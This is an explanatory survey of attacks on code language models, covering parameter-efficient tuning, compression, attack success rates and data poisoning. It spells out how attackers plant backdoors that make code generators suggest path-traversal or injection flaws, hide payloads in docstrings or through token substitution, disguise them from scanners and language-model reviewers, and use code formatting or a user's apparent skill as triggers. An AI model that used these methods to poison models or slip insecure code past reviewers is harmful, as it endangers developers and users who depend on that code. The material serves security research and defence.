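# Security attacks on code language models, and how parameter-efficient tuning and model compression change them

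## How code models are tuned and compressed, and where an attacker can reach them

A code model is a language model trained on source code. Programmers use code models to complete half-written functions, turn requests in English into programs, summarise unfamiliar code and check files for security flaws. A team usually gets its code model from outside, as it does a software library, and someone may have tampered with the model before it arrives. An attacker can plant bad examples in the public code used to train the model, publish a model with hidden behaviour, or write a program so that the model analyses it incorrectly. Research on these attacks is recent but already sizeable. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) covers 79 papers, and *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 68.

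Before using a released code model, teams usually adapt it to their own task by training a small set of parameters, a practice known as parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), and compress it to run on cheaper machines. Both steps change the model's parameters. An attack that works on the released model may therefore fail on the copy in a developer's editor, and a model that looks harmless on release may behave harmfully after these changes.

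### From public repositories to the editor

A code generator writes code. Given the top of a function, it produces the rest one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A code classifier returns a label, such as whether a C function contains a vulnerability, or whether two functions are clones, meaning that they do the same job. Generators and classifiers usually have different architectures, as *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) explains. Encoder-only models read the whole input at once and serve mostly as classifiers. The standard example is CodeBERT, with 125 million parameters; another is GraphCodeBERT, which also learns how data flows between variables. Decoder-only models such as StarCoder and Codex generate code. Encoder-decoder models such as CodeT5 read an input and then write an output, which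 suits them to summarising code or translating it between languages. An attacker wants a generator to put an insecure line in the developer's program, or a classifier to give the program the wrong label.

Code models are built and deployed in stages. In pre-training, a model's makers gather public code and train the model to fill in missing tokens or predict the next one. CodeBERT's training set held 6 million functions and 2 million pairs of functions and documentation, all from open-source projects. In fine-tuning, a team trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for one task. For vulnerability detection, that set is often Devign, which contains 27,318 hand-labelled C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. The team may then compress the model before hosting it on a server or shipping it as an editor plug-in. Different people often handle different stages, so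 a developer who installs the plug-in may have no way to inspect the data or training behind the model.

Running the model on the developer's own machine keeps source code private and avoids relying on a network connection. Some companies forbid their staff to send source code to outside vendors. *Greening Large Language Models of Code* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites Apple's ban on external AI tools as an example, and adds that over 20% of the reported issues with GitHub Copilot, a cloud-based coding assistant, concern network connections. But an uncompressed model runs poorly on a laptop. CodeBERT needs about 1.5 seconds for one prediction on eight processor cores, according to *Compressing Pre-trained Models of Code into 3 MB* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2022). That paper also cites engineers on Microsoft's Visual Studio editor, who set an upper limit of 50 MB for a plug-in and prefer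 3 MB, and other researchers who want an answer within a tenth of a second.

Models have grown since then, and energy use has become another reason to compress them. Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, point out that a heavily used model consumes most of its lifetime energy answering queries. A compressed model uses less energy per query and can run inside the editor on consumer hardware, without calling a remote server.

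### Tuning a small part of the model

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every parameter, so each new task produces another full copy of the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods freeze the original parameters and train a few new ones. People can share the file of new parameters, called an adapter, separately from the base model, but it has no effect until someone attaches it.

The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a model's parameters sit in large weight matrices. Take one such matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Full fine-tuning adds to it a change $\Delta W$ with just as many entries. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change a task needs has a simple structure, and they forced it into the product of two thin matrices:

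$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training keeps $W_0$ fixed and adjusts only $B$ and $A$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the product $BA$ is also zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model. A constant $\alpha/r$ scales the product, which saves retuning other settings when the rank changes.

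A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer. This cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB, and memory use in training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. A hundred tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up about 35 TB as full copies, compared with 354 GB as one base model and a hundred adapters.

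Once training ends, a team can merge the adapter into the model by computing $W_0 + BA$ and storing the sum as an ordinary matrix, so the adapter adds no delay at run time. Merging also hides the adapter, because the merged file has the same shape and size as the original, and a recipient without $W_0$ cannot subtract it to see what the tuning changed.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combines LoRA with compression. It stores the frozen base model in 4 bits per weight, converts each matrix back to 16 bits when it is used, and trains 16-bit LoRA matrices on top. This cut the graphics memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on a single professional card. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit base takes up 5,048 MB and the LoRA parameters 26 MB. Because the LoRA matrices take up so little memory, Dettmers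 and colleagues added them to every linear layer, and they found that this mattered more for matching full fine-tuning than the choice of rank.

Other PEFT methods leave the weight matrices unchanged and modify the model's activations instead. Li and Liang (2021) introduced one such method, prefix tuning, for text generation in *Prefix-Tuning*. It trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input at every layer. Later tokens attend to these vectors as if they were words, although they do not correspond to real words. Prefix tuning trained about 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. It matched full fine-tuning at describing tables in prose but did somewhat worse at summarizing news.

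Prompt tuning simplifies prefix tuning by adding trained vectors only at the first layer. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) train only a few vectors, which they place before the input. For an 11-billion-parameter model, five of these vectors contain 20,480 parameters in total. Because the method adjusts so few parameters, it depends on a capable base model. It matched full fine-tuning only at the largest model size they tried, and the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) also finds that the two methods perform equally well at around 10 billion parameters.

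(IA)³, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), trains vectors that rescale the model's internal signals. Each layer gets one vector for the attention keys, one for the attention values and one for the feed-forward part, and the model multiplies each signal by the matching vector, entry by entry. Rescaling the output of the 4096 by 4096 matrix above takes 4,096 trained numbers, 1/32 as many as LoRA uses at rank 16.

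In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) have since applied all five of these methods to code generators of 1 to 16 billion parameters. The number of trainable parameters affects security as well as cost, because someone who tampers with the tuning data can write a hidden behaviour only into the parameters that the tuning adjusts. There can be anywhere from a few thousand to many millions of these.

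### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The simplest scheme, absmax quantization, stretches a group of weights so that the largest in absolute value lands on the edge of the available range, and then rounds. For 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, Dettmers and colleagues write it as

$$X^{\text{int8}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127}{\text{absmax}(X)}\, X\right)$$

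Suppose three weights are 0.10, −0.42 and 1.27. The largest is 1.27, so the scale is 127 / 1.27 = 100, and the stored integers are 10, −42 and 127. Dividing by 100 recovers these weights exactly because each is a multiple of 0.01. Any weight between 0.095 and 0.105, such as 0.104, would also be stored as 10 and return as 0.10.

Using fewer bits leaves wider gaps between the values a weight can take. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, the same three weights become 1, −2 and 7 and return as roughly 0.18, −0.36 and 1.27, so the smallest has nearly doubled. One unusually large weight can cause similar errors because it sets the scale for all the rest, so practical schemes quantize weights in small blocks, each with its own scale. QLoRA uses blocks of 64 and spaces its sixteen 4-bit values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to follow. In any of these schemes, many different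 full-precision models round to the same compressed file, which an attacker can exploit.

Pruning removes weights from a model, usually by setting those with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Of the three weights above, 0.10 would be set to zero first. This unstructured pruning leaves the matrices with the same dimensions, so the file gets no smaller unless the software stores zeros specially. Structured pruning shrinks the model by removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers, but the reduction is limited. Even with all its layers removed, CodeBERT would still contain a table of about 150 MB that converts tokens into vectors.

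Knowledge distillation builds a new model. A small student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher model, and the teacher's probabilities carry more information than a bare label would. A temperature $T$ brings that information out. A model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and dividing the scores by $T$ first makes the probabilities more even. If a vulnerability classifier gives "vulnerable" a score of 4 and "safe" a score of 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at $T = 1$, but 73% and 27% at $T = 4$. The student then sees how close the decision was. In the version for code models in Shi and colleagues' 2022 paper, the student minimises

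$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{p_i}{T}\right) \log\left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i}{T}\right)\right) T^2$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the raw scores of teacher and student on example $i$, and $n$ is the number of examples. The factor $T^2$ goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015): a higher temperature shrinks the training signal from the teacher by about $1/T^2$, and the factor restores it, which matters when the student also learns from true labels. No true labels appear in the formula here. A team can therefore distil on any unlabelled code it finds, and the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with the rest.

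### What compression saves and what it costs

The 2022 paper by Shi and colleagues made distillation attractive for code models. Their tool, Compressor, uses a genetic algorithm to choose the student's architecture from about 11 million combinations of five settings, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Training each candidate would take far too long, so the algorithm looks for the design that does the most arithmetic per query within the size limit, assuming that more computation means more capacity to learn. The search takes about a second. Distilling CodeBERT for vulnerability detection then took 13 minutes, compared with 49 minutes to fine-tune the original.

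Shi and colleagues distilled CodeBERT, a 476 MB model, into a 3 MB student. Accuracy fell from 61.82% to 59.44% for vulnerability detection, on 2,732 test functions from Devign, and from 96.20% to 95.43% for clone detection, on 4,000 test pairs. Predictions were about four times faster, with vulnerability detection taking 347 milliseconds instead of 1,507. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible because the student kept 96% of the teacher's accuracy on Devign. That understates the loss, because random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. The teacher beat guessing by about 12 points, and the student lost a fifth of that advantage.

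Their successor tool, AVATAR, tunes thirteen settings instead of five, including the choice of tokenizer, and its search balances accuracy against size and computation. At the same 3 MB, it cut CodeBERT's time per prediction on vulnerability detection from 1,394 to 29 milliseconds and lost only 0.95 points of accuracy. On clone detection, AVATAR's CodeBERT student was much faster than Compressor's but less accurate, at 93.69% against 95.40%. The average accuracy loss across both tasks and both teachers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, was 1.67 points. The abstract reports that the students are up to 76 times faster and use up to 184 times less energy, but the detailed results for GraphCodeBERT on clone detection show larger gains, of 154 times in speed and 260 times in energy.

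The energy figures are less trustworthy than the timings. AVATAR's evaluation estimated energy from running time with an online calculator, and its search used the number of arithmetic operations as a proxy for energy. Barba Roque and colleagues measured energy use with a profiler and found that operation counts do not track it reliably. They also extended distillation from classifiers to CodeT5+ for code summarization, saving up to 90% of the energy and 86% of the memory with a modest loss of quality. This was harder than distilling classifiers because students that started from random weights ended up producing the same generic summary for every input, so the researchers had to copy the teacher's most important weights into the student before distillation.

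D'Aloisio, Traini and colleagues (2024) give the fullest comparison of all three techniques on one model in *On the Compression of Language Models for Code*. They fine-tuned CodeBERT for three tasks and compressed each resulting model. The table shows changes relative to the uncompressed model, with file size and speed taken from vulnerability detection. The quality measure differs by task. Vulnerability detection uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Code summarization uses SIDE, which measures how well a summary fits its code. Code search uses mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is higher when the right function appears nearer the top of the results.

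| Compression | File size | Time on a graphics card | Vulnerability detection (MCC) | Summaries (SIDE) | Code search (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | −51.4% | +107.4% | −2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4-bit integers | −59.3% | +201.6% | −8.5% | within 0.2% | −6.3% |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 0.0% | +6.2% | −20.6% | −42.4% | −52.1% |
| Pruning 60% of weights | 0.0% | +7.3% | −18.2% | −93.0% | −99.6% |
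| Distilled model | −48.8% | −47.7% | −10.1% | −70.6% | −52.4% |

Quantization kept nearly all the quality and halved the file size, but it made the classifier slower, probably because processors have fast paths for ordinary floating-point arithmetic but not for these formats. Pruning by weight size saved no space and made summaries and search much worse. The distillation row shows results for DistilBERT, a general-purpose model that other researchers had distilled from the English-language model BERT. To save computation, d'Aloisio and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT instead of training a student of CodeBERT. Its poor results on summaries and search may be due to missing knowledge of code as much as to any limit of distillation.

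All of these savings were achieved on small models. CodeBERT is under half a gigabyte, while the largest Code Llama, a code generator from 2023, takes over 130 GB, and none of these studies compressed a generator of that size into a 3 MB plug-in. The practical tools for large generators are quantization and LoRA, often used together. Evidence about distilled classifiers may not apply to large generators.

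### Where an attacker can reach the model

Every stage in bringing a code model to a programmer's editor depends on material from other people. In July 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger by uploading PoisonGPT, a tampered-with language model, to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. A threat model describes such dangers in terms of what an attacker can change, must know, and wants to achieve.

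| Point of attack | Who can alter it | What the attacker needs to know | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes code that a model maker may collect | Nothing about the model; only where its makers are likely to look | Insecure suggestions or wrong labels when a chosen pattern appears, or a less useful model |
| Weights | Whoever trains and publishes a model | The whole model, and for an attack during fine-tuning also the victim's task | Hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise performs normally |
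| Adapter | Anyone who shares a PEFT file | Which base model the victim will attach it to | The same hidden behaviour, in a small file that spreads easily |
| Compressed file | Whoever converts and uploads the small version, or publishes a full model that others will compress | Which compression method and settings users choose | A model that passes checks at full size and misbehaves once compressed |
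| Input | Anyone whose code the model will read | At least the model's answers; some attacks also need its probabilities or internal gradients | A wrong answer about a program that still works as before |

The first two rows follow Yang and colleagues' distinction between poisoning data and poisoning a model. An attacker who poisons data has no access to the victim's system and can realistically supply only a small part of the training set, which Yang and colleagues cap at 5%. An attacker who controls the training has no such limit but must preserve the model's ordinary performance, or nobody will adopt it. Yang and colleagues also describe a hybrid case, in which third parties supply prompt templates used to steer a large model and hide harmful instructions or examples in them.

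In most of these cases the attacker uses a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd variable name, a phrase in a comment or a piece of code that never runs. The payload is the output the attacker wants in response. In a code generator, it might be a database query open to SQL injection, a weakness that lets outsiders run their own database commands. In a code classifier, it might be the label "safe". A useful trigger does not change how the program behaves or attract a reviewer's attention.

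An attacker who can change only the input must exploit weaknesses the model already has. They do this with an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model answer wrongly while keeping the input's meaning. For a photograph, changing a few pixels is enough. Changes to code are more constrained, and Awal and colleagues list three conditions: the altered program must mislead the model, follow the grammar of the language, and behave exactly as it did before. Renaming a variable throughout a function easily meets the last two, so attackers often try it first.

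Some attackers only query the model and study its answers, either to recover pieces of the training data or to train a copy of the model. Chen and colleagues note that attackers can also use a copy to prepare adversarial examples in private.

### Attack success rate

Nearly every experiment on these attacks reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. The term covers two different measurements.

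For a backdoor, the researcher adds the trigger to a set of test inputs and counts how often the payload appears:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the model returns the payload}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

A careful test of a classifier leaves out inputs that would have received the attacker's label anyway. If that label is "safe" and a clean model already calls half the test functions safe, adding a meaningless trigger to every test function would yield an ASR of 50% for an attack that does nothing. The test should also report the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that answers "safe" to everything has an ASR of 100% even if it has no backdoor.

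For adversarial examples, the researcher starts from inputs that the model gets right and counts how many the attack can turn:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{\text{correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds a misleading variant}}{\text{all correctly answered inputs}}$$

ASR also depends on its denominator, which is the number of functions the model classified correctly before the attack. CodeBERT classifies about 1,689 of Devign's 2,732 test functions correctly. An attack that flips the prediction on 845 of those has an ASR of 50%, though it has changed the outcome on only 31% of the test set. Two models with different accuracy are therefore attacked on different sets of functions, which complicates any comparison between an original model and its compressed version.

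Attack success is harder to measure in code generators because they write insecure code even without an attacker. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its output in security-sensitive settings. An ASR for a poisoned generator is therefore hard to interpret unless the same prompts are also run through a clean one. Researchers usually draw several completions for each prompt, so the ASR also depends on whether they count completions or prompts. If each completion independently has a 5% chance of containing the payload, about 5% of completions will be bad, but about 40% of prompts will produce at least one bad completion in ten tries.

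## Poisoning the data that code models learn from

An attacker can poison a code generator simply by publishing harmful examples where its makers are likely to collect them.

A programmer using Flask, a Python framework for web applications, might write a download route, a function that receives a file name from a visitor and returns that file from a folder of reports. Flask's `send_from_directory` does this safely because it takes the folder and the file name separately and returns the file only if it lies in that folder. Another call, `send_file`, accepts any path. If the route passes it a path made by joining the folder to whatever name the visitor typed, a visitor can type a name that leads out of the folder and download the application's passwords. This weakness is called path traversal and is listed as CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses.

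### How a poisoned file becomes a suggestion

The attacker starts by publishing repositories in which download routes use the unsafe call. The code has to be grammatical Python, but it does not have to work, since nobody runs training files. It also has to reach the training set. Model makers often pick repositories by their GitHub stars, a measure of popularity that attackers can buy from online services. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported that 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 in Python.

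The model's makers download the poisoned repositories along with thousands of honest ones. They may remove duplicates and run a static analysis tool, a program that looks for known insecure patterns in source code without running it. Whatever survives goes into training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that each token $x_t$ becomes as probable as possible given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

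This loss does not distinguish good code from bad. Each training file that completes a download route with the unsafe call makes that completion more probable after similar lines, and each file that uses a safe call instead makes it less probable. Later, when a programmer types the first lines of a download route, the editor sends them to the model, which proposes the continuation that training made likely. The attack succeeds if that continuation contains the unsafe call and the programmer accepts it.

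*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested this pair of Flask functions on the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, Salesforce's code generator. The researchers took 40 real Flask files, cut each one off just before the download call, and had the model continue. Before poisoning, 5 of the 40 prompts produced the unsafe call at least once in ten tries. After the model was fine-tuned on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned, the number rose to 32. The researchers counted the best of three sampling settings, and 32 is the peak over three passes through the data, so an ordinary user would probably see the unsafe call less often. Even so, the rise is far too large to be explained by the model's existing tendency to produce unsafe code.

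Code classifiers are vulnerable to a similar attack. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, the attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger and carry a label the attacker chose. The trained model then assigns that label to any program containing the trigger.

### Hiding the payload, 2020 to 2024

Schuster and colleagues were the first to poison code completion. They attacked a system built on GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters, and Pythia, an older recurrent network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. Each payload was a single insecure choice, such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals which blocks of a message are identical, or SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. For each choice, they added at least 800 poisoned files to a training set drawn from 2,800 popular repositories.

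In the GPT-2 system, the attack raised the share of cases where ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100% on 1,500 test files. For SSLv3, the share rose from 2.2% to 90.5%. The model's accuracy on ordinary completions barely changed, so its users would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The attack was less effective on Pythia, where SSLv3 became the top suggestion in 39.5% of cases and ECB in none.

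Schuster and colleagues also aimed the attack at chosen victims. Files from one company or project often share a distinctive line near the top, such as a copyright notice, and a model can learn to make the insecure suggestion only below that line. When the attackers fine-tuned the model themselves, ECB became the top suggestion in 73.6% of files from the targeted projects and 0.3% of other files. When they could only add files to the training data, the attack was less selective, and the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%. Aghakhani and colleagues later repeated the targeted version on the Flask route, using one developer's signature line, and in the first pass through the data it worked about as well as the untargeted attack.

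Schuster's poisoned files contained the insecure call in plain view. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried the same method on cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a weakness that lets attackers run scripts in other users' browsers, a single existing rule in the scanner Semgrep caught every poisoned file. They proposed two ways to avoid detection. One, COVERT, moves the poisoned file into a docstring, the block of text that documents a Python function. Scanners ignore docstrings because docstrings never run, but models train on them. Averaged over four weaknesses and three passes through the data, models produced the payload at least once in ten tries for 41.3% of prompts with COVERT, compared with 41.9% with the undisguised attack.

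A defender could still search the docstrings for `send_file`. The other method, TrojanPuzzle, removes that clue by never writing the payload out in full. A Flask file that serves downloads usually imports `send_from_directory` in its opening lines, so the word "send" is already in the programmer's code. The attacker replaces "send" with a random word in both the import line and the unsafe call, using a different word in each poisoned example. The model learns to copy the word from the import line into the call. When a real file contains "send" in its import line, the model completes the unsafe call, even though no poisoned file contained that call.

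TrojanPuzzle's indirect lesson is harder for a model to learn. Its average success rate was 20.4%, half that of COVERT, and it peaked at 22 of the 40 prompts on the Flask download route. All three attacks had slightly lower success rates on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters. The choice of weakness mattered more than model size. The unsafe Flask call appeared 504 times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers collected, but their cross-site scripting payload appeared only seven times, and every attack did worse on it. The researchers suspect that rare payloads are harder to teach. If so, poisoning works best where it strengthens a mistake programmers already make, and the download route is one of the easier cases.

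In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out two gaps in this approach. Stripping comments and docstrings before training also removes the poison. And even if the unsafe call is well hidden in the training files, it appears in full in the model's suggestion, where a scanner can flag it. Their attack, CodeBreaker, puts the payload back in ordinary code and uses GPT-4 to rewrite it until scanners no longer recognise it, while keeping it exploitable. In the download route, the visitor's file name would still determine which file the server opens, but through code that matches no scanner's rule.

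To find out what scanners look for, Yan and colleagues studied the rules for 247 vulnerabilities. They used three scanners to guide the rewriting and two more to test whether the disguise worked on tools it had not been fitted to. After another round of rewriting, the code also got past language models acting as reviewers, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. CodeBreaker therefore disguises both the training data and the finished suggestion, which none of the earlier attacks did. However, its evidence on language-model reviewers is dated, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and a current model may well notice what it missed.

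### Triggers that users supply themselves

An attacker who poisons a code generator cannot type into the victim's editor, so the trigger has to be something programmers write anyway. In the attacks above, the trigger is mostly the task itself, such as writing any download route. That makes the attack easy to set off but also easy to notice, because everyone who writes such a route sees the same bad advice. Later work looked for triggers that are just as natural but more selective. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) distinguishes fixed triggers from adaptive ones, which vary with the surrounding code and so leave defenders no single string to search for.

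Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, proposed using the user's apparent skill. Their malicious model gives clean code to experts, subtly vulnerable code to intermediate programmers, and openly harmful code to beginners who will run it unread. They express the attacker's aim as

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{LLM}(x)}\big[A(s)\,(\kappa - D(s, C))\,T(\kappa)\big]$$

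Here $s$ is the code that the model returns for request $x$, and $A(s)$ is the harm it can do, from 0 to 1. $D(s, C)$ is the chance that a user of skill $C$ notices, $\kappa$ is the risk of exposure that the attacker will accept, and $T(\kappa)$ is how long the malicious model stays in circulation. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 and $A(s)$ is 0.8. A beginner who notices 5% of the time contributes 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.12 times $T$. An expert who notices 90% of the time contributes 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.56 times $T$, so the attacker does better to send the expert clean code.

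The experiments were simpler than the theory because the trigger was a fixed sentence, so no model had to judge anyone's skill. Wu and Sang fine-tuned five code generators of 3 to 15 billion parameters on 17,997 Python examples, some of them poisoned. In the poisoned examples, the request included the sentence "I cannot write code" and the answer began with a malicious script. They tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small programming problems, and counted an attack as successful if the script appeared. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, a short script appeared in 27% of StarCoder2-3B's answers to triggered requests and in all of Code Llama 7B's. When 20% were poisoned, most models reached 100%. No model produced the script for requests without the trigger.

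The exact wording of the trigger did not matter much. After training on ten phrasings, DeepSeek 6.7B responded to five new ones every time, and StarCoder2-15B did so 86% of the time. A model can therefore react to what a user means, which is harder to filter than a fixed phrase. However, recognizing a user who says they cannot program is much easier than inferring a user's skill from their code.

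### Poison with Style

In the *Poison with Style* attack (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the layout of the programmer's code. Many Python programmers use a formatter, such as Black or Yapf, to rearrange spaces and line breaks to follow a fixed style without changing what the program does. Tran and colleagues reviewed the hundred most-starred Python repositories and found that 68% of those they could assess enforce a style on contributions. A programmer who runs Yapf on a half-written download route adds the trigger without knowing it, and the code sent to the model contains no odd phrase or variable name.

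Tran and colleagues study an attacker who has more power than one who only publishes files in public repositories. They fine-tune an open model on their own data and assume that the attacker then uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure. The attack works only if programmers choose that model.

It targets five weaknesses: improper input validation (CWE-20), path traversal (CWE-22), operating system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). The researchers first searched six million public scripts for vulnerable examples to train on. The examples were too few and too varied, and a model fine-tuned on them wrote path traversal flaws only 14.2% of the time. The researchers then had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code generator, write 119,125 short scripts covering 220 uses in fields such as healthcare and finance. They used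 the static analysis tool CodeQL to sort the scripts into vulnerable and secure.

The model first learned to distinguish five formatting styles, using 100,258 real scripts. It then learned to link one style, Yapf, to the vulnerable version of a function and unformatted code to the secure version. Half of the examples in this second stage were poisoned to teach the insecure behaviour, or about 9,150 of the 18,300 examples for path traversal. The researchers used LoRA to train a separate model for each weakness.

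The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B when completing real scripts. ASR here means the share of completions in which CodeQL finds the targeted weakness, with one completion per prompt. HumanEval measures how well each poisoned model still solves ordinary problems, and the original model scored 85.4% on it.

| Weakness | Scripts tested | Original model, Yapf code | Poisoned model, Yapf code | Poisoned model, unformatted code | HumanEval after poisoning |
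|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 618 | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 80.0% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 441 | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 80.5% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 220 | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 79.9% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 251 | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 82.9% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 170 | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 73.8% |

On held-out synthetic scripts, which resemble the training data, the rates were mostly higher, at 87.6% for path traversal and 67.2% for SQL injection. The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the older CodeQwen1.5-7B. On CodeQwen1.5, raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 increased the path traversal rate on real scripts from 53.5% to 64.3%, so even a very small adapter could learn most of the backdoor.

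According to the abstract, the input-validation model lost less than 5% of its ordinary ability, but the detailed scores show losses of 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The SQL injection model lost 11.6 points on HumanEval, enough for a careful buyer to notice.

Using Yapf as the trigger also makes the attack look more effective than it would with a more common style. Yapf is the most distinctive of the five styles that the researchers tried, and the backdoor was less selective with Black, which is more widely used. With Black as the trigger, the command injection model wrote vulnerable code for 84.6% of triggered synthetic prompts and 48.4% of untriggered ones, compared with 93.0% and 24.4% with Yapf. The untriggered prompts were all unformatted code, so the tests didn't measure how often a model with Yapf as its trigger would write vulnerable code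 when given code formatted with Black.

Tran and colleagues tried several defences. Telling the model to write secure code barely changed the path traversal rate on synthetic scripts, which went from 87.6% to 87.2%. SVEN, a trained prefix that steers a model towards secure code, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but mainly by making the model worse at writing code. The share of its output that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

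The researchers also report results for two defences that retrain the model, both on the smaller CodeQwen1.5-7B, and neither came close to removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts lowered the path traversal rate from 85.8% to 81.9% and the SQL injection rate from 72.4% to 60.2%. BEEAR, which trains a model to behave safely even when its internal signals shift as they would under a trigger, left the rates at 81.8% and 57.8%. The researchers write that success under BEEAR stayed above 80% for every weakness, but their 57.8% figure for SQL injection contradicts this.

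CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, caught about three quarters of the command injection flaws in the model's output, but none of the flaws in input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. The experiment used CodeQL both to label the training data and to measure success, so a team that runs CodeQL with the same rules on its finished code would catch every completion that counts towards the ASR. In this respect the attack is weaker than CodeBreaker, whose payloads get past CodeQL.

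One countermeasure is to reformat code in a different style before it reaches the model. The researchers tested only a mild form of this, changing up to five settings in the Yapf formatter, and did not test a full switch to another formatter. For input validation, the attack's success rate on CodeQwen1.5 fell from about 97% to about 91% after one change and fell further with more changes. Training the model on slightly altered versions of the style raised the rate above 98%.

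### How much poison an attack needs

Researchers usually report the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which makes large models look safe. Earlier work on pre-training assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could place.

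In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger string. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked on both the smallest model and the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

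Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whatever the total. They fitted a curve to the results, with $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples and $n$ for the size of the set:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

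Solving for $\beta$ shows how little the clean data matters:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln (n/2) - \ln \ln (1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

Increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 raises $\ln(n/2)$ from 6.2 to 10.8, which adds only about five poisoned examples to the number required. The curve was fitted to three set sizes and may not hold far beyond them. The number required also depends on how the victim trains the model. With a set of 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

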